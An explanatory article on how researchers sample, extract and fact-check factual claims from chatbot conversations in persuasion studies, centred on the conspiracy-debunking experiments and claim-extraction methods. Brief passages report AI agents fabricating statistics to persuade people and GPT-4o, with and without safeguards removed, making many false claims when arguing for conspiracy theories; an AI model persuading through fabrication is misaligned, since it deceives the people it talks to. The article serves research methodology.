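# Fact-checking a chatbot's claims in a research study: sampling, rating and interpretation

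## What is being measured when a chatbot's claims are checked

Researchers who study how conversation with an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes people's beliefs often check, after the experiment, whether the system's statements were true. They choose which saved conversations to examine, list the factual statements in the chatbot's messages, compare each one with evidence, and report the share that was wrong, usually as a single percentage.

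A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write replies to what people type. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Participants in the treatment group then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers had given the model the participant's reasons and instructed it to argue against the theory. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words, and such replies are full of dates, figures and events. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) prints examples from a later set of conversations, including a message with the statement that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its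 top edge to hold it out.

The chatbot composed each message during the session, in reply to what one participant had just typed, so nobody could approve the text in advance. In older survey experiments on persuasion, researchers typically gave everyone in the same condition one prewritten text, which they could verify before the study began. In the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues acknowledged that they could not ensure the accuracy of every claim, and they hired a professional fact-checker, who rated the 128 claims in a set of example conversations.

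### Reasons for checking

A fall in belief in a conspiracy theory after a conversation with a chatbot can show that people give up mistaken beliefs when they meet good evidence, but only if the chatbot's evidence was good. If the chatbot invented a document or statistic, the fall would show credulity at least as much as openness to reason. Costello and colleagues raised the possibility that falsehoods make for more compelling arguments, in which case a model with fewer restraints could be more persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, describes an experiment by Timm and colleagues that gives this some support. AI agents instructed to make up plausible statistics shifted people's positions more than standard human arguments did. But one set of arguments was written by AI and the other by humans, so the comparison doesn't show how much the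 fabrication added.

Varying whether the chatbot uses facts also does not show whether its claims are true. In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues instructed the model in one condition to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. They also had language models sort the claims in its messages into types, such as specific empirical claims and moral or political evaluations. Both procedures concern the kind of statement in a message. True and false statistics both count as specific empirical claims, so their accuracy needs a separate check.

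Researchers also have a duty to the people they recruit, because a participant who reads a false statement during the session may go on believing it and may repeat it to others. In the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues debriefed all participants and told them about the limitations of generative AI models. A general warning like this does not correct any particular false statement. To do that, researchers need to know which statements were false and who read them.

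The same paper also proposes using AI outside the laboratory, to write summaries for people who search the internet for a conspiracy theory and to run social media accounts that reply to users who share one. Anyone considering running such a tool would want to know beforehand how often it misinforms people.

These purposes do not all require the same figure. To explain a change in belief, researchers want to know whether the participants who read false claims were also the ones who changed their minds. If the concern is harm to participants, one dangerous falsehood about a vaccine matters more than a hundred wrong dates, and an average hides it. A decision about deployment depends on the chatbot's accuracy with its eventual users and their questions, which may differ a good deal from those in a survey of paid volunteers.

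### Claims, checkers and error rates

A claim is a single statement of fact in a chatbot's message that evidence could show to be true or false. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, similarly define a factual claim as one that people can objectively verify. The sentence about the rod in the Apollo flag is a claim. "You raise a fair question" and a suggestion to read more widely are not claims, because a checker cannot test opinion, advice or general rhetoric.

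A fact-checker is a person trained to verify statements against sources. Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for short tasks, usually lack that training. An LLM judge is a language model that rates claims in place of a person. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any use of one language model to evaluate another's output, typically against written criteria. Because LLM judges work quickly, some researchers use one to check every claim in a corpus.

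The error rate is the number of units that the checker judges wrong, under a stated rule, divided by the number checked. The unit can be a claim, a message or a conversation, and the choice can change the rate a lot. In an invented example, 10 conversations each contain three chatbot messages and 12 claims. A fact-checker judges 6 of the 120 claims false, and these appear in four messages from two conversations. The error rate is then 5 percent of claims, 13 percent of messages (4 of 30) and 20 percent of conversations. The rate also depends on the rule. If the fact-checker rates another 6 claims misleading, and the rule counts misleading claims as wrong, the rate for claims doubles to 10 percent.

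### False about the world, or unsupported by a source

People often call such errors hallucinations, but the word has more than one meaning. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage in a summary that the original document does not support, even if the passage is true. As language models became more capable, the meaning widened again to include false statements about the world.

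Liu and colleagues give an invented example of each kind. In the first, a news article reports that a company, TechCorp, had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, but a model writes in its summary that TechCorp exceeded expectations. A checker needs only the article to find this error. In the second, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami, when the winner was Jon Fosse. No article accompanies the question, so the checker has to consult an outside source.

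An answer can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. When a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document. In another example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. By the end of 2024 that answer was false, but it was consistent with the training data. Bang and colleagues would call the Tokyo answer a failure of factuality and reserve the word "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input.

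Other researchers define hallucination differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) includes any unqualified statement that a human expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. A claim for which nobody can find evidence either way is therefore a hallucination under the second definition, whereas Liu and colleagues would mark it unknown. Such disagreements are part of why Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, want researchers to debate what a concept means as well as how to measure it.

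The choice was fairly simple for the 2024 conspiracy experiments because the researchers gave the model no article to summarize, so the fact-checker assessed whether its claims were true of the world. A test of how faithfully the same model summarizes documents measures something different, even if its result is also a percentage.

### From conversations to a percentage

A check has seven steps, and a mistake at any of them can affect the final figure. Survey researchers have long examined their own work using a method called total survey error. *Linking Administrative Data* (2017) describes it as cataloguing the errors that can arise at each stage, from the list of possible respondents to the final estimate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adapts the idea to evaluations that use language models.

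Researchers first need a sampling frame, the full list of conversations from which they draw the ones to check. For *WildClaims*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) started with WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between real users and ChatGPT. They removed the conversations that were not in English and those about mathematics or coding, which left roughly 381,000. A frame has a coverage problem if it doesn't match the conversations that the conclusion is about. For example, it may omit every session a participant abandoned halfway, even though the researchers meant to describe all sessions.

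The researchers draw a sample from the frame. Joko and colleagues selected 3,000 conversations at random. Researchers who instead choose conversations that look typical or read well may favor tidy exchanges with fewer errors than the rest.

The next step is claim extraction, in which a person or a language model turns each message into a list of separate claims. A claim can become unclear when it is taken out of its conversation. Joko and colleagues give the example "It was released in 2010", where "It" is the first iPad. A checker who sees only the extracted sentence can't tell what "It" refers to and may test the wrong statement.

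Verification is the search for evidence about each claim, and the checker may rely on an outdated source. The checker then rates the claim, turning the evidence into a verdict such as true, misleading or false. Problems with rating often come from the threshold between verdicts. For example, two careful people with the same evidence can disagree over whether a generously rounded figure is true or misleading.

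The researchers then compute the rate of false claims. They can easily make the mistake of dropping the claims nobody could verify without reporting it, which leaves a percentage that describes only the claims with readily available evidence. Finally, they interpret the result. The researchers' instructions, the topics and the participants all helped determine which claims the model produced, so the share of false claims in one experiment is not a measure of how often the model hallucinates in general.

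### Chance error and systematic error

A larger sample reduces some of these errors but not others. Chance error arises because random samples from the same frame usually differ slightly in how many false claims they contain. Halving it takes about four times as many independently drawn claims. Systematic error, or bias, pushes the result in the same direction each time, whatever the sample size. *balance* (2023), a paper about software for correcting skewed samples, gives the example of a magazine that polled 10 million people but mispredicted an election because its sampling frame did not match the population of voters.

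Suppose one claim in ten in a corpus is false, and the checker misses half of the false ones because the refutations are in archives she cannot search. With samples of 100 claims, the measured rate of false claims will scatter around 5 percent; it might be 2 percent in one sample and 8 in another. With 100,000 claims, it will be very close to 5 percent, which is still half the true rate.

Random checking errors can also bias the measured rate of false claims. If 10 of 1,000 claims are false and a checker gives the wrong verdict on a random 2 percent of the 1,000, she will mark about 20 true claims as false and will probably catch all or nearly all of the 10 false ones. She will then report a rate of about 3 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. The errors don't cancel because there are far more true claims than false ones to misjudge. A larger sample doesn't help, since checking 100,000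 claims with the same carelessness would also give about 3 percent.

The margin of error published with a percentage normally covers only the chance error of sampling. *Linking Administrative Data* reports that the public and the media look mostly at this margin (the familiar "19 times out of 20"), although survey specialists trace much of the error in many surveys to the questionnaire, the collection of answers and the adjustments for people who did not respond. Repeating the ratings does not expose systematic error. An LLM judge that is consistently wrong about an event will give the same wrong verdict on every run, and its consistency may look like accuracy. The framework in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* covers reliability, meaning how much the ratings vary with factors such as the judge and the wording of the instructions.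 It treats whether a judge is correct as a separate question, which requires external data on which statements are true.

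## Choosing which conversations to check

In the 2024 conspiracy study, Costello and colleagues analyzed data from 2,190 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. They randomly assigned about 60 percent to a treatment group, which debated the theories with GPT-4 Turbo. The rest, the control group, talked with the same model about something unrelated. The model could not browse the web, so it argued from what it had learned in training. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first of two studies, and 12.3 points more in the second. The effect had not faded when the researchers contacted the first study's participants again two months later.

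One professional fact-checker rated all 128 claims the model made in "representative example conversations" from each of 11 major topic clusters. The fact-checker judged 127 true (99.2 percent), one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias in any of them.

The 128 claims were not a random draw from everything the model told participants. About 1,300 people had a treatment conversation, and at a dozen claims each they would have read more than 15,000. In the accepted manuscript and its supplement, Costello and colleagues do not explain how they chose the conversations or how many the fact-checker read. If they took one from each of the 11 clusters, they sampled less than 1 percent of the 2024 study's treatment conversations, with an average of just under 12 claims in each. That average is plausible given later experiments with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o. In *AI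 can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) counted between 12 and 13 substantive, checkable claims in an average conversation.

To form the topic clusters, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo summarize each participant's theory in a sentence, converted the sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ran an algorithm that groups sentences with similar numbers. The algorithm found 14 clusters, the largest with 310 statements about the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the smallest with 15 about government surveillance. It left 594 statements, or 29 percent, in no cluster. If the researchers took their examples only from the clusters, they could not have selected a conversation about one of these other theories. Many of them were probably less familiar, and GPT-4 Turbo may have had less information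 about them than about the Kennedy assassination or the moon landing.

### Sampling designs

In a simple random sample, researchers number all the conversations and let a random number generator pick some of them, so every possible set of the chosen size is equally likely and nobody has to judge which conversations are typical. Joko and colleagues chose their 3,000 WildChat conversations this way. The error rate in the sample estimates the rate for the whole list, and the researchers can calculate how far off the estimate may be by chance.

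However, small random samples tend to miss rare topics. Kennedy theories made up about 15 percent of the statements in the 2024 study, and theories about the death of Princess Diana made up less than 2 percent. A random draw of 11 treatment conversations would include, on average, one or two about Kennedy and about three that belong to no cluster. About five in six such draws would include none about Diana.

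Stratified sampling avoids such gaps. Researchers divide the list into groups, or strata, and draw at random within each one. They can then report an error rate for each stratum and combine these into an overall rate by weighting each stratum by its size. The method helps most when the strata differ in accuracy, and topics can differ a good deal. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with conversations on 60 issues. The share of claims classed as accurate ranged from 83.5 percent on one issue to 99.3 percent on another, with a median of 96.4 percent, and five issues fell below 90 percent. A researcher who checked only one issue could therefore have reported an error rate as low as 0.7 percent or as high as 16.5 percent.

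The strata can also consist of single messages. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to evaluate a stratified sample of 198 chatbot messages. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model's accuracy ratings agreed with human ones. Having enough messages of each kind helps with that comparison, even if the sample's mix differs from that of the full set.

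Researchers who draw whole conversations at random and check every claim in them are using cluster sampling, where each cluster is a conversation (not a topic, as in the 2024 study). Because they have the whole conversation, fact-checkers can see what "it" or "that report" refers to, and can often use the same sources for several claims. The researchers also learn what share of conversations contained an error, which they need to compare participants who read a false claim with those who did not.

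The drawback is that claims from one conversation tend to resemble each other. They concern the same topic, and the model may build on an early mistake in later messages. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* covers 12,681 claims from 1,448 conversations. The 545 claims that fell short of the accuracy threshold all came from 367 of those conversations. A researcher therefore usually learns less about the overall error rate from 12 claims in one conversation than from 12 claims in 12 different conversations.

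Researchers who check whole conversations can either pool all the claims and compute one rate, or compute a rate for each conversation and average those. The pooled rate gives more weight to conversations with many claims. In the same experiment, 95.7 percent of all claims were accurate, while the average accuracy per conversation was 96.2 percent. Weighting also matters when researchers save work by drawing conversations at random and checking one random claim from each. A claim in a conversation with five claims is then four times as likely to be chosen as a claim in a conversation with 20. If long conversations have a higher error rate, the raw error rate from this sample will be too low.

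In purposive sampling, researchers pick conversations by judgment, perhaps to cover every major topic or to look for the worst errors. A single false claim in such a sample proves that the model sometimes misinforms people. A sample with no false claims shows that the model can argue accurately on those topics, but it does not give an error rate, because the chosen conversations may differ from the rest in unknown ways. For example, a researcher who picks a clear, typical Kennedy conversation may pass over one in which the participant mentioned an obscure document and the model responded by inventing another document.

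If Costello and colleagues drew a conversation at random from each topic cluster, they had a small stratified sample of whole conversations, which could support a rough error rate for the theories in those clusters. The sample was purposive if they chose the conversations by judgment. The phrase "representative example conversations" fits a purposive sample better, although it does not rule out a random draw. Without a description of how the conversations were selected, it is safer to conclude only that in some conversations on each of 11 common themes, GPT-4 Turbo argued against conspiracy theories without making a statement that the fact-checker considered false. That was useful to know in 2024, when readers might reasonably have expected the model to invent evidence. But it does not estimate the error rate across the experiment. Even if 128 claims had been drawn independently at random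 and none were false, the result would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3 percent.

### The sampling frame

A random sample is representative only of the list it was drawn from, so researchers have to decide which conversations belong on that list, based on what they want to know.

Whether to sample the conversations of excluded participants depends on the research question. In their first study of 2024, Costello and colleagues excluded 157 people who had not described a genuine conspiracy theory, 56 who rated their theory below the midpoint of the belief scale, and 55 whose theory the model had summarized inaccurately. They let people who met these exclusion criteria finish the experiment, and they published every participant's conversation. A researcher who wants to find out whether accurate evidence explains the change in belief should sample only from the participants in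 the analysis, because a random sample of all the published conversations could give the wrong answer. That wider sample would suit a study of how many people the experiment misinformed, since the excluded participants also read the chatbot's messages.

In the second study, 1.2 percent of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments, and their conversations stayed in the analysis. The model was still instructed to argue the participant out of the belief, which it could not do honestly, so it might have made false claims. A random sample of 100 treatment conversations from that study would include about one such conversation, so a researcher who wanted to know how the model handled them would have to sample them as a separate stratum.

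The published numbers leave some doubt about who was in the analysis. In the manuscript, the two studies have 774 and 1,553 participants, which makes 2,327 rather than 2,190. Most of the gap probably comes from excluding the 9.4 percent of participants in the second study who reported that the model had summarized their theory inaccurately. Without them, that study has 1,407 participants, which matches the sum of its reported gender counts. The two studies then total 2,181, nine fewer than 2,190.

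In 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, issued an editorial expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while the editors investigate. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that Costello and colleagues had found inconsistencies between the screening criteria in the manuscript and those in their published analysis code. They had also found extra rows in the public dataset, caused by an error in merging code. They sent *Science* corrected results, which they said matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello predicts that none of the findings will change, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

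All of this concerns the effect on belief. Phelan does not mention the 128 claims, and Retraction Watch does not report that anyone has checked them again. But the problems in the dataset matter for drawing a new sample, because that requires a correct list of the participants and their conversations.

Dropouts can also distort the list. If participants quit because the chatbot told them something absurd, researchers who keep only finished conversations lose the ones they most need to check. This can't have made much difference in the 2024 study, where the overall attrition rates were 1.8 and 3.7 percent. It could matter much more on DebunkBot, a public website that Costello and colleagues set up to let anyone discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Dollman (2025) found in *Debunkbot Analysis* that the site's weekly numbers fell about tenfold when he removed visitors who had not finished.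 Most of these visitors had only come to look at the site, but a researcher would still need to find out how many had left during a conversation.

About a third of DebunkBot's users asked the researchers not to use their data. Dollman regretted this because he thought people suspicious enough to refuse were the ones researchers would most want to study. Their refusal affects a claim check if the chatbot made different claims to them. People who distrust researchers may bring up different theories or press the model harder for evidence, and researchers can't tell from the remaining conversations what it told them.

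Different versions of a model may also have different error rates. Costello and colleagues used one version of GPT-4 Turbo in their first study and a newer one in their second, but they give a single result for the 128 claims. DebunkBot also ran on two models, the older GPT-4 Turbo version and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Dollman counted 665 mentions of an assassination attempt on Donald Trump among the theories that DebunkBot's visitors described. The first attempt during the 2024 campaign was in July, and Costello and colleagues had already used the older GPT-4 Turbo version that January, so its training data could not have included the shooting. A check of DebunkBot should therefore record which model wrote each message and look separately at conversations about recent events.

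Control conversations usually do not belong on the list. In the 2024 study, the control group discussed the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. The model's instructions for the first two topics were mainly to get people talking about their own experiences, so those conversations required few factual claims. If 15 of 60 treatment conversations contain an error and none of 40 control conversations do, including the control conversations lowers the share of conversations with an error from 25 to 15 percent. The error rate per claim would probably change less, because the control conversations would add few claims.

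When a study has several treatment groups, a single figure for all of them can hide the most important difference. In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was uncertain about. They used a language model with web access to rate all 95,707 claims from 0 to 100, so they did not draw a sample. The table gives the percentage of claims rated below 40, which the researchers counted as explicitly false.

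| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against the theory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | 4.0% |

With equal numbers of claims from both groups, the standard model would have a combined rate of nearly 14 percent. That is three times its rate when it argued against a theory, and well below its rate when it argued for one. Because the rate differed with the side the model argued, the 128 claims from GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against conspiracy theories, are not evidence of how accurate it would have been if instructed to argue for them.

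### Weighting the results

Researchers often have good reason to check a higher proportion of one kind of conversation than of others. They then have to correct for this when they calculate an overall rate.

Suppose a study produced 1,000 conversations with 10 claims each. 900 of the conversations were on ordinary topics, where 1 percent of claims are false, and 100 were on contested topics, where 9 percent are false. The researchers can check only 100 conversations. A simple random sample would include only about 10 on contested topics, which is too few to learn much about them, so the researchers draw 50 conversations at random from each group instead.

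If the sample matches the true rates exactly, the fact-checker will find 5 false claims among the 500 on ordinary topics and 45 among the 500 on contested topics. That is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. This is much too high an estimate for the whole study, because contested topics make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the conversations.

To correct it, the researchers multiply each group's error rate by its true share of the conversations and add the results:

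(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 9%) = 0.9% + 0.9% = 1.8%

We can also calculate this by weighting each checked conversation by the number of conversations it represents. The 50 ordinary conversations represent 900, so each counts as 18, and each contested conversation counts as 2. The 5 false claims on ordinary topics represent 90 in the full study (5 × 18), and so do the 45 on contested topics (45 × 2). The total is 180 false claims out of 10,000, or 1.8 percent.

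The shares of conversations work as weights here because every conversation has the same number of claims. If conversations on contested topics had 20 claims each, the study would contain 9,000 claims on ordinary topics and 2,000 on contested ones. About 90 of the ordinary claims and 180 of the contested ones would be false, for an overall rate of about 2.5 percent. The weights for an error rate per claim have to reflect how many claims each group contains.

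The right weights also depend on the population the researchers want to describe. The raw figure of 5 percent would be correct for a service where half of all conversations were about contested topics. Kennedy theories formed the largest cluster in the 2024 study, but the September 11 attacks were the most common topic among DebunkBot's visitors in Dollman's data. If accuracy varied by topic, the same error rates for each topic could produce different overall rates for the study and the website.

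Weighting by topic could also change the result of the 2024 check. This example assumes that the fact-checker read one conversation from each of the 11 clusters, with about 12 claims per conversation, and that the topics included Kennedy and Princess Diana. Without weighting, these two conversations count about equally, although Kennedy theories were roughly nine times as common. Weighting would raise the share of misleading claims from 0.8 percent to nearly 2 percent if the one misleading claim came from the Kennedy conversation, or lower it to about 0.2 percent if it came from the Diana conversation.

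Weighting can't make up for conversations that had no chance of selection. If the fact-checker read none of the 29 percent of conversations outside the topic clusters, there is no error rate for that group to weight. If none of the claims inside the clusters were false but 5 percent of those outside were, the rate for the whole study would be about 1.5 percent, but the check would have found no false claims.

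### Safeguards

Researchers can prevent many doubts about selection by writing down a rule before they read any conversations, ideally in a public preregistration. The rule should specify which conversations they will sample from, how they will divide them into strata, and how many they will draw from each. It should also cover awkward cases, such as conversations that contain no checkable claims. If researchers replace all of these, they will overstate the share of conversations with an error.

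Researchers who check every claim don't have to choose a sample, but they still have to make other choices. In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues had to decide which claims were substantive enough to concentrate on and what threshold to use for calling a claim false. They acknowledged that they had not preregistered the accuracy analysis.

Researchers can publish the random seed they used to draw the conversations, which is the number a program starts from when it generates random numbers. Anyone who runs the same program with the same seed on the same list will get the same conversations. This shows that the researchers did not pick the conversations by hand, but they could still have tried 20 seeds and kept the one with the best result. They can rule that out by putting the seed in the preregistration or by using a number they do not control, such as the result of a public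 lottery on a date they named in advance.

Researchers also need to save the exact list of conversations they sampled from. An extra row near the top of the file moves every conversation below it down a place, so the same seed produces a different sample. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that journals should reproduce a paper's results from the authors' data and code before accepting it. If the code included the draw, the journal could also confirm the selection of conversations.

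Published transcripts let other people repeat the check or draw a better sample. Costello and colleagues put the conversations from the 2024 study online in a searchable application, so a reader can have someone check the claims in a random sample of the treatment conversations. To re-examine the original 128 claims, the reader would also need to know which conversations they came from, and neither the manuscript nor its supplement lists them. A table with an identifier for each conversation, the text of each claim and the fact-checker's rating would be enough. If some participants agree to the research but do not want their conversations published, the researchers can still sample those conversations and release only the ratings.

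## Splitting conversations into checkable claims

Once researchers have chosen their conversations, they have to turn the chatbot's messages into a list of claims. Suppose a participant who doubts the Moon landings asks for physical evidence, and the chatbot gives this invented reply:

> You're right to ask for physical evidence. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon in July 1969 and brought back about 50 kilograms of rock and soil. They also left a reflector there, which observatories in France and New Mexico still use to measure the distance to the Moon. I suggest reading about those measurements before you make up your mind.

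The weight is wrong. The astronauts brought back about 22 kilograms, or nearly 50 pounds. Everything else the chatbot tells the participant about the mission is true.

### From a reply to a list of claims

The extractor, who may be a person or a language model, first finds the sentences that make factual claims. In this reply, those are the middle two. The extractor sets aside the first sentence, which is a compliment, and the last, which is advice. The extractor also leaves out predictions if nobody can yet know whether they will come true, but a statement that a space agency plans a landing is a checkable claim about the agency's present plans.

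Many sentences mix fact with opinion. Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify, a claim extraction program in which a language model discards a sentence, keeps it, or rewrites it to keep only the part that evidence could test. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good extractor keeps the numbers of stars and stripes and drops "iconic". People do not always agree on which sentences contain a factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark such sentences in a set of chatbot answers. Their agreement was only 0.44 in the first practice round, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.72 in the final round, after they had practiced and discussed their disagreements.

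The extractor then rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense without the sentences around it. In the example, "They" becomes "Armstrong and Aldrin" and "there" becomes "on the Moon". Claimify does this before it splits the sentence, and it drops the sentence if the context doesn't settle the meaning. A checker can't test "They will update the policy next year" without knowing who "they" are, which policy it is and which year is next. Dropping such sentences prevents the checker from testing something the chatbot never meant, but vague writing then gets less scrutiny.

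A claim can look complete but lack the context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith defends government regulations. A checker who sees only "John Smith supports government regulations" may find that he opposes them in health care and mark the claim false. To measure how often missing context changes the verdict, they had a language model write a fuller version of each claim and then searched for evidence on both versions. When they searched with Google, the verdict changed for 11.5 to 13 percent of claims, depending on the extraction method. Some of these changes may reflect random variation between the two searches, but the share is still large compared with the error rates of a few percent that persuasion studies often report.

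Next, the extractor splits compound sentences and decides how to list repeated claims. If the chatbot gives the wrong weight in all three of its messages, the extractor can list the error three times to measure how much of what the participant read was false, or once to count distinct errors. If the same false claim appears in 200 conversations, a checker can look it up once, but the claim should count in all 200 because different people read it.

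Researchers also need a rule for hedged statements. If a chatbot writes that some historians believe a photograph was retouched, the extractor can record the claim as "some historians believe the photograph was retouched" or as "the photograph was retouched." The second version is stronger than what the chatbot wrote and may be false. But the hedged version can be almost impossible to refute, because a rater would have to show that no historians hold that belief. Researchers can keep the hedge and label the claim as hedged, then report the error rate with and without hedged claims.

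### Coarse and fine splitting

An extractor who treats each factual sentence in the Moon reply as one claim gets two claims. The sentence with the wrong weight is false, so the error rate is 50 percent. Splitting the sentences into clauses gives four claims, about the landing, the samples, the reflector and its use today, and the rate falls to 25 percent. A finer split gives eight:

1. Neil Armstrong landed on the Moon.
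2. Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon.
3. Armstrong and Aldrin landed in July 1969.
4. Armstrong and Aldrin brought back rock and soil.
5. The rock and soil weighed about 50 kilograms.
6. Armstrong and Aldrin left a reflector on the Moon.
7. An observatory in France still uses the reflector to measure the distance to the Moon.
8. An observatory in New Mexico still uses the reflector to measure the distance to the Moon.

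Only the claim about the weight is false, so the error rate is now 12.5 percent, although the participant read the same message each time.

Finer splitting does not always lower the rate. The extractor could replace claims 4 and 5 with "Armstrong and Aldrin brought back about 50 kilograms of rock" and "Armstrong and Aldrin brought back about 50 kilograms of soil". The list would still have eight claims, but two would be false, so the rate would be 25 percent again. This split also changes the meaning, because the chatbot gave a combined weight for the rock and soil.

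Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that an extractor could keep splitting a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York until it reached "California exists". Claims like that are almost always true, so including them lowers the measured error rate. Large claims have the opposite problem. *TriQua* (2026) points out that a single wrong detail, such as a year, makes the whole claim false even if the rest is right, and proposes giving such claims partial scores.

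People and programs also split text differently. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compares human annotators with ChatGPT on 277 sentences worth checking. The annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of the sentences, and ChatGPT usually produced more. Error rates per claim are therefore comparable between two studies only if the researchers split the text in much the same way. Readers can judge this more easily if researchers publish the extraction instructions and the list of claims.

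### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Much of the current work on automated extraction builds on *FActScore*, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). They asked three AI systems, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI, for biographies of 183 people. A language model broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. Human annotators revised the list, and others compared each fact with Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on each sentence would often have hidden which facts were supported.

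A biography's score is the share of its facts that are supported. A system's score is the average across its biographies, with refusals excluded. Every fact has equal weight, so a middle name counts as much as a murder conviction. ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI 71.5 percent.

Annotators also labeled some facts irrelevant, which happened often with PerplexityAI because it copied unrelated search results. The published percentages add up only if these facts stayed in the denominator and counted against the system. Excluding them would have raised PerplexityAI's score to about 85 percent.

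FActScore's extraction suited biographies but left pronouns in claims, such as "His notable film credits include The Game". In 2024, Wei and colleagues adapted the method for other topics and called their version SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE uses FActScore's splitting instructions. A language model then replaces vague references, removes claims it classifies as irrelevant, and searches Google for evidence.

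In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticized both methods for extracting everything, including opinions and trivia. SAFE's lists included "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". SAFE also turned one sentence into four overlapping claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. If Longwood House were not a museum, this single error would produce three false claims.

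Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it, and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. The language model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims. VeriScore extracted 2.31 claims per sentence when models continued passages from nonfiction books, and 0.03 when they wrote stories. Human raters preferred its lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments, but the researchers had told them to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce.

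Metropolitansky and Larson later ran several methods on the same set of Microsoft Copilot answers. The table includes DnD, which splits a sentence and fills in missing context in one step.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Sentences without facts correctly skipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
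| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 2.7% |

All four methods used the same language model, so the differences come from the instructions and amount of context each method gave it. VeriScore missed nearly half of the verifiable details, while SAFE and DnD extracted claims from almost every sentence, whether or not it contained a fact. Metropolitansky and Larson compared their own method with competing methods on one dataset, and relied largely on a language model to judge the results. The claim counts do not depend on that judgment, though, and the largest is almost four times the smallest. The totals in large persuasion studies, which sometimes reach hundreds of thousands of claims, also depend on the extractor.

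### Effects of extraction errors on the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested how much the splitting method affects the final score. They took existing biographies written by 12 language models, split them in seven ways, and scored every version with the same automated checker. Depending on the method, the score for GPT-4's biographies ranged from 35.6 to 56.1 percent, and the number of claims per biography from 36 to 78.

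The lowest score came from a method that splits sentences by their grammar and produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". GPT-4 scored between 51.1 and 56.1 percent under the other six methods and ranked first among the 12 models. It fell to third under the grammar-based method, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B. A poor splitting method can therefore change the ranking of models as well as their scores.

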